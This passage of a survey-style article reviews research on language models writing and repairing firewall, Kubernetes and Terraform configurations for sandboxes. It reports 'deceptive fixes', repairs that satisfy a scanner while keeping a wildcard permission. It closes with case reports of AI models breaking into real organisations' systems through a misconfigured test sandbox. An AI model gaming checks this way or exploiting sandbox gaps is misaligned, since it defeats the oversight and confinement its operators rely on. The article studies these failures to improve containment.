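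Most of the checks only produce warnings. The software blocks a rule only if the form is incomplete or the rule breaks the ban on anywhere-to-anywhere traffic. The mistake that matters most for confinement is a rule that lets a sandbox connect to every destination, and the software would allow it because the rule names a specific source.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes a system that writes configurations in YANG, a standard format that software can translate for different manufacturers' devices. A checker returns error messages to the model, which then corrects the configuration. The system was tested with GPT-4o on 13 requests from network operators, three times each. In the first versions, 33.33% were valid YANG. Repeated corrections fixed 87.5% of the syntax errors within five rounds, and human reviewers judged 76.92%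 of the final configurations correct.

The remaining faults included inconsistent addresses, devices the model had left out, and missing deny rules in access-control lists. More rounds of the same feedback would not reveal a missing deny rule, because a list without one is still valid YANG. Whether the omission exposes anything depends on how the switch handles traffic that matches no rule. Lin and colleagues do not report how many configurations had this fault.

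Information about the network mattered as much as the checker. Without a way to look up the current configuration, the system produced no correct results, even with the syntax checks. When it received the relevant files in their original format, 46.15% of its configurations were correct. This rose to 76.92% when the model first described those files in plain English.

A loop could also return the results of behavioural tests. Protogeros and colleagues recommend this for repairs, with a verifier that checks each proposal before anyone applies it. Such a loop can catch a missing deny rule only if somebody has specified the traffic that the rule should block.

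### Which tasks allow an automatic check

*Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, September 2026) examines which network tasks have an automatic test that is easy to run and needs no reference answer. Such a test checks a condition that every correct answer must satisfy, so an answer that fails is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

The useful measure is therefore the false-accept rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

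| Task | What the check requires | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find contradictory requirements | No answer of "no conflict" if the text both allows and forbids the same connection | 0% |
| Translate requirements into a specification | Only places and addresses from the request, and about the right number of rules | 5.6% |
| Turn a log entry into a general template | A template that can reproduce the entry | 14.4% to 30.0% |

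Questions about telecommunications knowledge had no such check, because a wrong answer looks just as well formed as a right one.

The check for translated requirements does not catch swapped destinations. Suppose that one sandbox is allowed to reach an email service and another is allowed to reach a database. If the model swaps the two destinations, every name still comes from the request and the number of rules is still right, so the specification passes even though both sandboxes have the wrong access.

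The 0% applies only to contradictions that the software can read directly from the text. Failing to find one does not prove that the requirements are consistent, and the full system still gave the wrong answer in 1.4% of cases.

That system, Touchstone, has seven small models answer each question and sends uncertain cases to GPT-5.5. It answered 98.6% of the contradiction tasks and 93.8% of the translation tasks correctly, while sending 16% and 17% of cases to the larger model. GPT-5.5 alone scored 100% and 99.2%. On eight tasks that required code for calculating routes, it solved half.

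GPT-5.5's 100% and NetInspector's lower results come from different tasks. Masood and Nofal took their requirements from a 2024 benchmark in which conflicting requirements name the same place and addresses. To find a conflict in NetInspector's benchmark, a model may have to know who belongs to which group or which cable two connections share. GPT-5.5 is also a much stronger model than those in the NetInspector study. Its score shows that a current model can find contradictions within a text, but it is little evidence that the model can find conflicts that depend on facts outside the text.

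### How little of this concerns firewalls

None of NetConfArena's 96 kinds of task involves setting up a firewall, and it uses access-control lists only to select routes. In Cornetto, two of the 27 kinds of fault concern access-control lists that filter traffic. Router and firewall configurations both use addresses, ordered rules and many of the same commands, so a model that confuses addresses in one will probably do so in the other. But a routing task usually succeeds when traffic reaches its destination, whereas a firewall must also block unwanted traffic.

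Soares and colleagues tested firewalls only in software-defined networks, where a central program called the controller controls how switches handle packets. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and BlackBox.ai to write a controller that filters traffic by IP address, and ran each program on four small simulated networks.

With a one-sentence request, three of the four firewalls worked after corrections and BlackBox.ai's never did. With a longer request that listed the necessary functions, all four worked without corrections. Each tool wrote one program per request, so the improvement could partly be due to chance. The short request also didn't specify what traffic to block, so a test could show whether the firewall ran and followed its own rules, but not whether those rules matched what the user intended.

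Two of the firewalls that counted as working included a server that would need a separate security review. DeepSeek and BlackBox.ai added these servers to the controller when given the longer request, and DeepSeek's accepted new rules over the network while the firewall was running. If such a server doesn't check who is sending the rules, a sandboxed program that can reach it could permit its own traffic.

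Lee and Chen, in *Can AI Outsmart Firewall Errors?*, studied whether models understand how firewall rules interact. They asked four reasoning models from mid-2025 to write lists of 100 rules that contained certain irregularities, and then to find the irregularities in all 200 lists. In one type, shadowing, an earlier rule matches everything a later rule would match. An ordinary program that compared every pair of rules supplied the correct answers. OpenAI's o3 was best at writing the lists and Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding the irregularities, but no model did well at both.

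These irregularities are not always mistakes. Lee and Chen's list includes a broad rule that follows a more specific one, a pattern found in the correct nftables sandbox file shown earlier. The faulty version, with `drop` first, is a case of shadowing. A model's score on this test therefore measures how well it reasons about rule order, not how often it makes dangerous errors. The ordinary program also finds such overlaps more reliably.

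Moving rules from one manufacturer's equipment to another's is also a common job, and there is little evidence on how well language models do it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cross-Vendor Firewall Configuration Migration* (Zaman, 2026) compared Claude and ChatGPT on a single migration task, which is not enough to estimate an error rate. Migration is difficult because similar settings can have different meanings. In traffic routing, for example, an operator can label links with colours. Lin and colleagues note that if a path lists several colours to include, a link needs only one of them on Juniper equipment but all of them under Cisco's equivalent setting.

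Default rules create the same problem for firewalls. A Cisco list copied line by line into an nftables chain loses its unwritten final deny.

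## Container and system-call restrictions

Container settings limit what a program can do to the machine it runs on, so a mistake in them can let the program escape without making any connection the firewall forbids. Capable models can fix most faults in these settings when given a scanner's report of them. There is far less evidence on whether models write safe settings from scratch.

### What the settings prevent

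Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. The file that describes a pod is called a manifest, and its security block for one container might read:

```
securityContext:
  runAsNonRoot: true
  allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
  readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
  capabilities:
    drop: ["ALL"]
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

- `runAsNonRoot: true` makes Kubernetes refuse to start the container if its program would run as root.
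- `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a process from gaining more privileges than the process that started it, for example by launching a program that always runs as root.
- `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` stops the program from changing the container's own files, such as replacing a tool with a tampered copy.
- `drop: ["ALL"]` removes every capability, as `--cap-drop=ALL` does on the command line.
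- `RuntimeDefault` switches on the container software's standard system-call filter, which blocks some dangerous calls that ordinary programs rarely need. Unless an administrator has changed the defaults, Kubernetes applies no filter without this line.

One setting can cancel another. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) points out that if a container has the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability, Kubernetes allows privilege escalation even where the configuration file forbids it. A container's own settings also override those of its pod, so a safe value for the pod does not guarantee a safe container.

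None of these lines limits which machines the container may contact. Pods can exchange traffic freely by default, and a separate file, a network policy, restricts it. For the one-service sandbox, the main part of that file could be:

```
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 203.0.113.10/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
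```

If a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy lists `Ingress` (inbound traffic) instead of `Egress` (outbound traffic) under `policyTypes`, Kubernetes ignores the outbound rule. It blocks all inbound connections to the pod and leaves all outbound ones open, which is the reverse of what the sandbox needs. The agent's requests to its service still succeed, so nothing looks wrong.

### Rules learned from logs

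A model can write a narrow network policy only if it has information on which connections a program needs. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) takes this information from logs. It gives a model the configuration files and a summary of the application's logged network connections, requests to Kubernetes and actions inside containers. The model then writes new network policies and roles (lists of what a program may do through Kubernetes), or tightens existing files.

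The researchers tested KubeGuard on two demonstration online shops, with programs called load generators imitating customers. Precision is the share of the model's entries or changes that were right, and recall is the share of the required ones that it made:

| Task | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write roles | 100% | 100% | 61.6% | 68.9% |
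| Write network policies | 94.5% | 92.6% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Tighten roles | 100% | 91.4% | 97.5% | 75.8% |
| Tighten network policies | 99.0% | 94.0% | 88.9% | 38.5% |
| Tighten container settings | 97.5% | 89.4% | 68.9% | 80.4% |

These results come from a chain of prompts that analysed the files and logs before writing anything. With a single plain prompt, GPT-4o's network policies had a precision of 81.9% and a recall of 70.6%. audit2rbac, an ordinary program that writes roles from logs, included every permission needed, but only 20.8% of the permissions it granted were correct.

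Low recall can mean that a role is too strict or too permissive, depending on the row of the table. In a new role, a missing permission blocks something the program needs. When a model tightens an existing role, recall also falls if the model leaves in a permission it should have removed. GPT-4o did this with databases and similar services, keeping access that appeared nowhere in the logs.

The logs also defined the correct answers, so the scores cannot be used to detect gaps or attacks in the logs. If a week-long recording misses a shop's monthly connection to its backup service, a policy that blocks the service counts as perfect. If an intruder was sending customer data to an outside server during that week, a policy that allows the connection also counts as correct. KubeGuard's prompts tell the model to look for anomalies and unauthorised access, but the load generators' traffic provides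 little evidence of how well that works.

Recording for longer helps only if the program does something new in the extra time. Sgan Cohen and colleagues recorded a week of traffic and found that the network logs hardly changed after about four hours. But the traffic came from a load generator, which repeats a limited set of actions, so the logs would stop changing quickly whether or not they covered everything a real shop does. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs representative traffic. Even a complete recording of a sandboxed AI agent would show only what the agent did, and the owner may want to forbid some of that.

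### System-call filters

Recordings caused the same problem in the seccomp session described earlier, in which a developer had ChatGPT write a filter from the output of `strace`, a tool that lists every system call a program makes. Many of the listed calls come from startup, when the system launches the program, loads its libraries and reserves memory. The developer switched the filter on after startup, so the program no longer needed those calls, but ChatGPT's filter allowed them anyway.

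Alhindi and Hallett counted 15 unnecessary calls, including the one that starts other programs, in this filter and in the similar one that another participant wrote by hand. The two filters covered 26 and 27 calls, while three of the other working filters covered 9 to 11.

ChatGPT's filter was also too narrow. It left out the call the program uses to exit after an error, because the recording had captured only a normal run. According to Alhindi and Hallett, the developer trusted the generated filter despite its flaws. The developer had chosen ChatGPT to save time but took longer than anyone else who finished. This is a single session with an unnamed version of ChatGPT, but it shows that a model can produce a flawed filter when the recording it works from is unsuitable.

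Other software has generated filters from recordings for years, with similar difficulties. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes a method that covers 96.4% to 99.8% of system calls. If a program needs 50 different calls, 98% coverage leaves one out, and a strict filter may kill the program when it makes that call. *BEACON* (2025) presents a tool that runs containers in emulated environments to capture behaviour that earlier recording methods missed. Better recordings mainly prevent over-restrictive errors, and somebody still has to decide which of the recorded calls the program should be allowed to make.

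### Repairing container settings

In most tests of models on container settings, the model receives a faulty file and has to correct it. Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 Kubernetes files from popular projects in which Checkov had found problems. For each problem, the model received Checkov's message, the source code of the violated rule and documentation about it. The model had up to five attempts, and a file passed only if Checkov found no problems at the end.

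Mistral Large 2 repaired 94.3% of the files, and GPT-4o-mini repaired 40.2%. GPT-4o-mini still reduced the total number of findings by about 91%, so many of the files it failed to repair probably had only a few findings left. It had particular trouble with settings that control privileges. Mistral Large 2 introduced about 24 new findings across the 1,000 files.

Ye and colleagues evaluated these repairs only with Checkov, whose rules can miss how settings interact. The rule on privilege escalation, whose code the paper reproduces, checks only whether `allowPrivilegeEscalation` is set to false. A container that also keeps `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` passes this rule, even though the setting then has no effect. Another rule may catch the capability. Ye and colleagues say their repairs preserve how the applications work, but they did not run the repaired containers to check.

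A larger test, by Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, used 10,000 Kubernetes files and three scanners. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did as the researchers added help:

| Help given to GPT-5.4 | Corrected | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty file only | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| The type of fault | 89.9% | 1.8% |
| The type and a description | 90.6% | 1.5% |
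| The type, a description and a format-repair program | 98.6% | 0.2% |

Much of the first improvement came from readable output. GPT-5.4 introduced 519 new faults when given only the fault type, and 79 with the format-repair program. The new-fault counts in the first and third rows are less trustworthy because they are identical for five of the six models tested, which suggests a copying error.

The format-repair program makes files valid by filling in missing fields with default values and deleting invalid sections, but this could also remove a protection. If a model misspells the name of a security setting, deleting the line leaves a valid file without that setting, and only a scanner with a matching rule would detect the omission.

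Developers often leave such faults in place. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable versions of 73 projects and found that developers had corrected only 72 of 336 faults. They had corrected 16% of the faults in access and privileges. Automatic repair could therefore help even if imperfect, provided it doesn't stop the application from working.

### Repairs that break a service

A repair can satisfy the scanner and still stop the application. Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, built a test system of 36 healthcare services and planted 31 faults. For 25 of them, a correct repair depended on the running system, such as which services call each other. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted every repair with and without this information:

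| Kind of setting | Correct without live information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Network policies | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Capabilities | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Roles | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| All 25 faults | 11 of 99 | 78 of 100 |

Without the information, the models usually applied standard security advice. For example, they blocked all outbound traffic from a service that had to call another one. They also removed every capability from services that needed one to open their network port. A service missing that capability never starts, and the services that depend on it fail too.

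Shaikh chose these faults because they require live information, so the 11% does not estimate how often repairs succeed in ordinary use. On the other six faults, the models were right in 23 of 24 attempts with or without the extra information. The scoring also compared each repair with an expected value instead of running it, so it could reject a repair that worked but allowed more than necessary.

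The broken connections are over-restrictive errors, which people are likely to notice. They can still weaken security if somebody restores the old, broad setting to get the service working again. The errors in roles were more directly dangerous. Even with the live information, models often limited a role to the right type of object but didn't name the specific object. A program that should read only one stored password could then read every password in its part of the system.

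Results were more favourable in *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), where Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus repaired all 20 Kubernetes files with each of the three methods tested. The paper attributes this partly to the simple structure of Kubernetes files, which typically lack the links between resources that complicate Terraform. Shaikh's results suggest that such links do exist in a running system, and that a model that sees only the file cannot find them. Earlier repair systems, such as GenKubeSec from 2024, checked their output against Kubernetes' format rules, which do not cover these links either.

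### Settings written from scratch

Many of the scanner studies tested generated Terraform or CloudFormation. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* is therefore wrong about infrastructure code in general when it states that researchers typically test models on repairing human-written files instead of generating new ones. The claim is more accurate for containers.

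The survey also attributes weaknesses such as running as root and keeping unnecessary capabilities to generated Kubernetes manifests and Dockerfiles (the build instructions for container images). But it supports this with a study of human-written manifests and a repair experiment, neither of which measures how often models make these mistakes when they write new files.

A few studies test models on generating configurations. KubeGuard writes new roles and network policies, but only from logs. Shaw's benchmark includes generated Kubernetes files, but has the counting problems described earlier. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) describes a pilot test that included a minimal set of policy checks but did not involve submitting the files to a Kubernetes server.

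*Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) tests ten models on building Docker environments for software projects. It measures whether the project's tests pass and how much time and computing the work takes. It does not measure security, so a container that runs as root with every capability can score as well as a tightly restricted one.

*FDE-Bench* (2026) is the closest match to the task of building a sandbox. Agents receive a specification and must produce container images, manifests and health monitoring, which programs then test. Some of the tests check security settings, but according to the benchmark's documentation, they verify specific properties and cannot show that a system has no vulnerabilities.

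The benchmark also needs its own sandbox because the agents can run any command. Its developers test the sandbox's isolation with live probes before each release. They designed the sandbox to stop accidental and opportunistic access, but acknowledge that it is not meant to withstand a hostile model attacking the kernel, partly because the Docker service inside it runs with full privileges.

The only direct evidence on seccomp filters appears to be one developer's session with ChatGPT. There seems to be no published test of language models writing policies from scratch for AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that restrict which files and other objects a program may use.

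## Repair experiments and fixes that satisfy only the scanner

When a model receives a scanner's report on a faulty file, it can usually remove many of the findings. Removing them is much less effective at making the file do what its owner wanted, because the report covers only what the scanner's rules check. Some repairs remove the finding but leave the dangerous permission in place, although the main published estimate of how often this happens is based on 14 cases.

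### One round of scanner feedback

After their generation test, Vargas and colleagues gave each model the raw Checkov and Trivy output for its own file and had it rewrite the file once. The table covers valid files at all three levels of security instruction, so the first-round rates differ from those given earlier for the detailed level alone. Each cell gives the figure before and after revision.

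| Model | Valid files | Trivy passes | Checkov passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 435, 355 | 17.7%, 61.4% | 0.5%, 2.8% |
| Claude Opus | 410, 346 | 56.8%, 49.7% | 8.5%, 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401, 341 | 42.9%, 39.0% | 0.5%, 10.0% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397, 171 | 0.5%, 42.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 249, 53 | 3.2%, 5.7% | 0%, 0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 132, 52 | 3.8%, 26.9% | 3.0%, 3.8% |
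| Magicoder 7B | 108, 38 | 0.9%, 13.2% | 0%, 2.6% |

GPT-5.4 gained 43.7 percentage points on Trivy but only about two on Checkov. Vargas and colleagues explain that a local edit often resolves a Trivy finding, which points to one resource, while many Checkov findings require new parts, such as encryption keys or logs. The pass mark also matters, since a file that loses seven of its eight Checkov findings still fails.

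The number of valid files fell for every model after revision. Files that had already passed both scanners left the sample because they had nothing to correct. WizardCoder had no such files, but its count still fell from 397 to 171, so most of its missing revisions were probably no longer valid Terraform. If all missing files count as failures, WizardCoder's Trivy pass rate after revision is 18% instead of 42%, and GPT-5.4's is about 50% instead of 61%.

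Claude and Gemini seem to have done worse on Trivy after revision. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to a harder sample, since the 64 Claude files and 60 Gemini files that had already passed both scanners were dropped. Removing 64 passing files would lower Claude's first-round pass rate from 56.8% to about 49%, almost exactly its rate after revision.

But only about 35 Claude files and two Gemini files passed Checkov in the paper's first round, so no more than that can have passed both scanners. The other missing files must have dropped out for another reason, probably because the revised versions were invalid. The samples before and after revision therefore differ too much to show whether the two models made their files worse.

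### More rounds

*IaC-Guard-V* gave three newer models up to three attempts to repair each of 50 faulty Terraform files. A repair succeeded if Checkov could read the file, the targeted rule no longer failed and no other rule had started to fail. With a single attempt and a general instruction to fix the security problem, the models repaired 44% to 50% of the files. When they received Checkov's results after each failed attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 92%, Llama 4 Maverick 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%.

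In one example where this feedback helped, a file created virtual machines with unencrypted disks, and Sonnet first removed the machines' public addresses. That plausibly improved security but left the disks unencrypted. Checkov's encryption rule, which tests exactly the setting that needed to change, still failed, and Sonnet switched encryption on in its second attempt.

Part of the improvement may come from how the benchmark defines success. When the prompt named the rule and the faulty resource, the single-attempt success rate fell to between 32% and 42%. The files come from Checkov's test collection, and many contain several deliberately faulty resources. A model could correct the named resource, as instructed, and still fail because another resource in the file broke the same rule. The feedback then showed that the rule was still failing. Opus repaired 17 files on the first attempt,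 28 on the second and one on the third.

More rounds of repair can also undo earlier work. Agyekum and Santos followed 5,968 repair sequences by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, with up to five rounds each. In 13.8% of the sequences, at least one rule that passed in one round failed in the next. Under a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%.

The two counts differ when one rule applies to several resources. Suppose a file declares two firewalls that both pass a rule, and a repair opens one of them. The broad count includes this as a regression, but the strict count does not, because the other firewall still passes. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict count because they consider most of the extra cases measurement artifacts. But a sandbox with one newly opened firewall is no longer closed, so the strict count could miss the most important kind of regression.

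The average share of rules passed rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.1% after three rounds, then hardly changed, slipping to 82.6% in the fifth. The paper treats this drop as a drawback of continuing. But repair stopped once a file passed every rule, so the later averages cover the more difficult files, and the drop may be unrelated to the repairs.

### Five checks on 288 repairs

In these experiments, a repair counted as successful if the scanner's results improved. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, June 2026) added further checks and human inspection. It tested three models on 96 Terraform modules (sets of files used together), for a total of 288 repairs. Of the modules, 68 came from public projects, and 28 contained a single defect that the researchers had inserted. The model received the complete file and one Checkov finding, and had one attempt at each repair.

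Five checks followed:

1. Checkov no longer reports the targeted finding.
2. Checkov reports no findings at all in the repaired file.
3. `terraform validate` accepts the file.
4. `terraform plan` can work out what the file would build. The researchers used invented credentials and did not contact a cloud provider.
5. The resulting plan can be compared with the plan from before the repair.

| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
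|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted finding gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Whole file clean | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Valid | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Plan produced | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Plans comparable | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

The researchers treat Gemini as the main model. A file could fail one check and still go on to the next, which is why there were more valid files than files that no longer had the targeted finding.

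The drop from 83.3% to 10.4% is less alarming given the prompt, which told the model to address only the one finding and leave unrelated resources alone. A model that followed these instructions left every other finding in the file.

Many of the planning failures had little to do with the repairs either. Modules from public projects often depend on outside components that the test environment could not load, and only 14 of the 68 reached the comparison of plans. When the researchers supplied substitutes for the missing components, 45 reached it. Of the 28 modules with inserted defects, 23 reached it without substitutes.

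### A repair that changes nothing

Alsaid and colleagues call a repair a deceptive fix if it removes the scanner's finding and produces a valid plan but leaves the security problem in place. The term does not imply that the model intended to deceive. Their classification includes a category for deliberate evasion, but they placed no cases in it because the models' answers contained no reasoning that could reveal a motive.

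One of their cases began with a policy that allowed every S3 action on every resource. In simplified form:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
```

The repair split this into a narrow statement and a second one that kept the wildcard:

```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::project-data/*" },
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" }
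```

The second statement still allows everything, so the first has no effect. The holder can still overwrite or delete files anywhere in the account's storage. A reviewer who looks only at the added lines sees a specific address and may mistake it for a restriction. The solver comparison described earlier would show that the two policies are equivalent.

(A scanner that inspected every statement would still find this wildcard. According to Alsaid and colleagues, Checkov's rule looks for it only in certain positions, and the repairs moved it to a nested or secondary block.)

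Some of the repairs did reduce access. In another case, the model replaced full control over IAM (`iam:*`) with permission to read its settings (`iam:Get*`), again for all resources. This deceptive fix removed the power to grant new permissions, although the paper states that all such fixes left permissions unchanged or worse. The holder could still inspect every user and role, so the fix only reduced the problem.

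### What the 71.4% rests on

Human inspectors examined the repairs whose plans could be compared. Of Gemini's 14 repairs of real modules, they judged 10 (71.4%) deceptive and three correct, and the other did not remove the finding. GPT-4o had nine deceptive fixes out of 14, and Claude had eight. None of the three models produced a deceptive fix among its 23 repairs of inserted defects.

With 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate runs from 45% to 88%. The interval covers only sampling error. The 14 modules were the ones out of 68 that worked in the test environment, so they were not a random sample.

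Gemini's rate of deceptive repairs appears much lower when the additional modules that became testable with substitute components are included. Inspectors examined 31 of its repairs to these modules and found 28 correct, three that had not removed the finding, and none that were deceptive. These are probably the modules that raised the total from 14 to 45. If so, the rate across all the real modules examined is 10 out of 45, or 22%. The paper reports this group separately and keeps 71.4% as its headline figure.

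Alsaid and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models and concluded that the problem is systemic under the conditions they tested. But 14 cases per model are too few to detect even a large difference. A model with four deceptive fixes out of 14 would not have differed significantly from Gemini, which had ten (p = 0.057 in a two-sided Fisher test). The three models may well be alike, but this comparison is weak evidence that they are. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt, so the rate may not apply to current models that receive feedback and try again. *IaC-Guard-V* tested newer models with feedback, but it would have counted a deceptive fix as a success if no new rule failed.

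The paper also overstates how hard these repairs are to detect by describing them as passing all five checks. Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes introduced a new Checkov finding, so at most one can have passed the second check, which requires a completely clean file. Holding back every repair with a new finding would have caught those nine, but it would also have held back 10 of Gemini's 23 correct repairs of inserted defects.

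### A rule number that does not match

Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes involve one rule, CKV2_AWS_11. *TerraProbe* describes it as a ban on IAM policies that apply to all resources, but Vargas and colleagues list it as the rule that requires flow logs, which was one of the most frequent failures in their test.

Other evidence supports Vargas and colleagues. Checkov's rule index lists its rules against full administrator rights and wildcard actions under other numbers, including CKV_AWS_49, CKV_AWS_62 and CKV_AWS_63. Agyekum and Santos name three further IAM rules, none of them CKV2_AWS_11. Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, gives the matching number APPSEC2_AWS_11 to a low-severity rule on flow logs in *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*. The two numbering systems appear to correspond, so *TerraProbe*'s description of CKV2_AWS_11 is very probably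 wrong.

Alsaid and colleagues may simply have studied a wildcard rule and printed the wrong rule number. But if the repairs really targeted the rule on flow logs, rearranging an IAM policy could not have removed the finding, and the account of those nine cases would be wrong. The original files in the study's replication package should show which is true. For now, *TerraProbe* is more useful for explaining how a deceptive fix can work than for measuring how often models produce one.

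There is other evidence that repairs can satisfy a scanner without solving the problem. Alsaid and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Low, Cheh and Chen in which GPT-4 removed 84.7% of Checkov's alarms, but 20.4% of these apparent successes broke Terraform's format rules or did not address the actual misconfiguration. The container described in the previous section, which forbids privilege escalation but keeps `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, is a similar case.

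### Why a model might produce a deceptive fix

Alsaid and colleagues propose three causes:

- Training data. Public projects may contain many files that developers rearranged to satisfy Checkov, and few that show what a rule is meant to protect. A model trained on them would learn the rearrangements.
- A gap between the rule and its purpose. The rule looks for an asterisk in a particular place, while its purpose is to prevent unlimited access. Moving the asterisk satisfies the rule.
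- An incomplete prompt. The models received the rule's number and name and the location of the fault, with a request for a minimal patch. The prompt did not state what should be true of the permissions afterwards.

The first two explanations predict that deceptive fixes will cluster around rules that test where a piece of text appears. Nine cases from one rule fit that prediction, but they cannot show which explanation is right. The third is easy to test by adding a sentence such as "no statement may grant access to all resources" and repeating the experiment. Alsaid and colleagues recommend this test but have not run it.

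Missing information could be a fourth cause. To replace `"Resource": "*"` correctly, a model must know which storage areas the program uses, and the file may not list them. Guessing could break the program, a risk the model avoids by keeping the wildcard somewhere else. The Kubernetes repairs in the previous section improved greatly once the models had information about the running system, which makes this explanation plausible for Terraform too.

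As a remedy, *TerraProbe* includes a short filter that searches the plan for any policy statement whose resource is exactly `*`. According to Alsaid and colleagues, it catches all nine wildcard cases. But the filter also just matches text, so it would miss `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which covers all S3 storage, and flag statements whose wildcard is legitimate. A model that received the filter's output as feedback could likewise learn to satisfy only the filter.

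### Repairs tested against example requests

*CloudFix*, from December 2025, gives the model feedback on what a policy allows. It starts with a faulty AWS policy and a list of requests, each marked with whether the policy must allow or deny it. A solver checks the policy against every request and looks for the cause of each error. The cause may be an allow statement that admits a forbidden request, a deny statement that blocks a wanted one, or the lack of any statement that allows a wanted request. The model receives this diagnosis and rewrites the policy, for up to five rounds.

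The researchers tested this on 282 faulty policies from an AWS user forum. A repair was complete if the policy handled every request on the list correctly. These are the results for CodeLlama 7B, with and without the diagnosis:

| Requests per policy | Complete repairs, requests only | Complete repairs, with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
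| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The diagnosis helped most with 10 and 30 requests. At 50, the model usually failed with or without it. CodeLlama 7B is small, and the study's three other small models completely repaired only 7% to 14% of policies with 30 requests. The failures at 50 may therefore reflect the limits of small models more than those of the method, but the study included no large model to test this.

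Some of the failures with 50 requests would be dangerous in use. The model sometimes dropped a condition that restricted access to certain IP addresses, or replaced the intended user with the account's root identity. In other cases it produced invalid files until it reached the output limit. The solver rejects a policy only if one of the listed requests exposes the mistake, so it could miss a dropped address condition if no listed request came from a forbidden address.

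In a separate test, the researchers repaired policies using 20 requests each, then tried 15 similar requests that were not on the list, such as requests for other files in the same storage area. The repaired policies handled 84.9% of these correctly, which shows that the model did more than copy the examples into the policy. The policies may still have been too broad, because an overly broad wildcard would also correctly allow every similar request that the policy is meant to allow.

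Software built most of the study's requests from parts of the faulty policy and reversed some of the expected answers at random, so these requests did not represent what any real owner wanted. In a smaller test, GPT-5 wrote requests for 10 policies from the forum users' own descriptions of their problems. Repairs then raised the share of correctly handled requests from 46.7% to 86.4%. But GPT-5 had also seen the corrected policies, which an owner with a broken policy would not have, so the test does not show that a description alone is enough.

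### What each kind of feedback can correct

A model can correct only the errors that its feedback reveals. The types used in these experiments and in the earlier solver studies contain very different amounts of information about what the owner wants:

| Feedback | What it contains of the owner's intent | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and deployment errors | Almost nothing | Any mistake in a file that builds |
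| Scanner findings | A general rule, which may or may not match the intent | The wrong address, or a wildcard that has moved |
| Comparison with the old plan | Nothing, but it shows what the repair changed | An unwanted change that looks reasonable |
| Requests to allow and deny | The intent for those requests | Any request not on the list |
| Minimum and maximum limits, checked by a solver | The intent for every request that the limits cover | An error in the limits themselves |

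Scanner findings are a proxy for intent. They work well for settings that almost every owner wants, such as encrypted disks, but badly when the right answer depends on one system's purpose. Example requests, solver limits and the tests of network behaviour described earlier capture that purpose directly, but somebody has to write them.

For the one-service sandbox, the short list of test connections given earlier could serve as feedback. The forbidden connections on that list are essential, because a model told only that the service must work could meet that requirement by deleting the firewall.

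## Misconfigured sandboxes around AI systems: case reports

In 2026, models from four AI companies broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, using an internet connection that should have been closed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the test environments. Anthropic found the fault in July, after it had gone unnoticed for about six months.

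### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs and finding six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

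In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of data on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Claude found real systems and entered them with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and Axios corrected its news story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, because the models had not "escaped".

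In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which it found while preparing material for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case of similar severity.

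| Model | Runs | What led it to real systems | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
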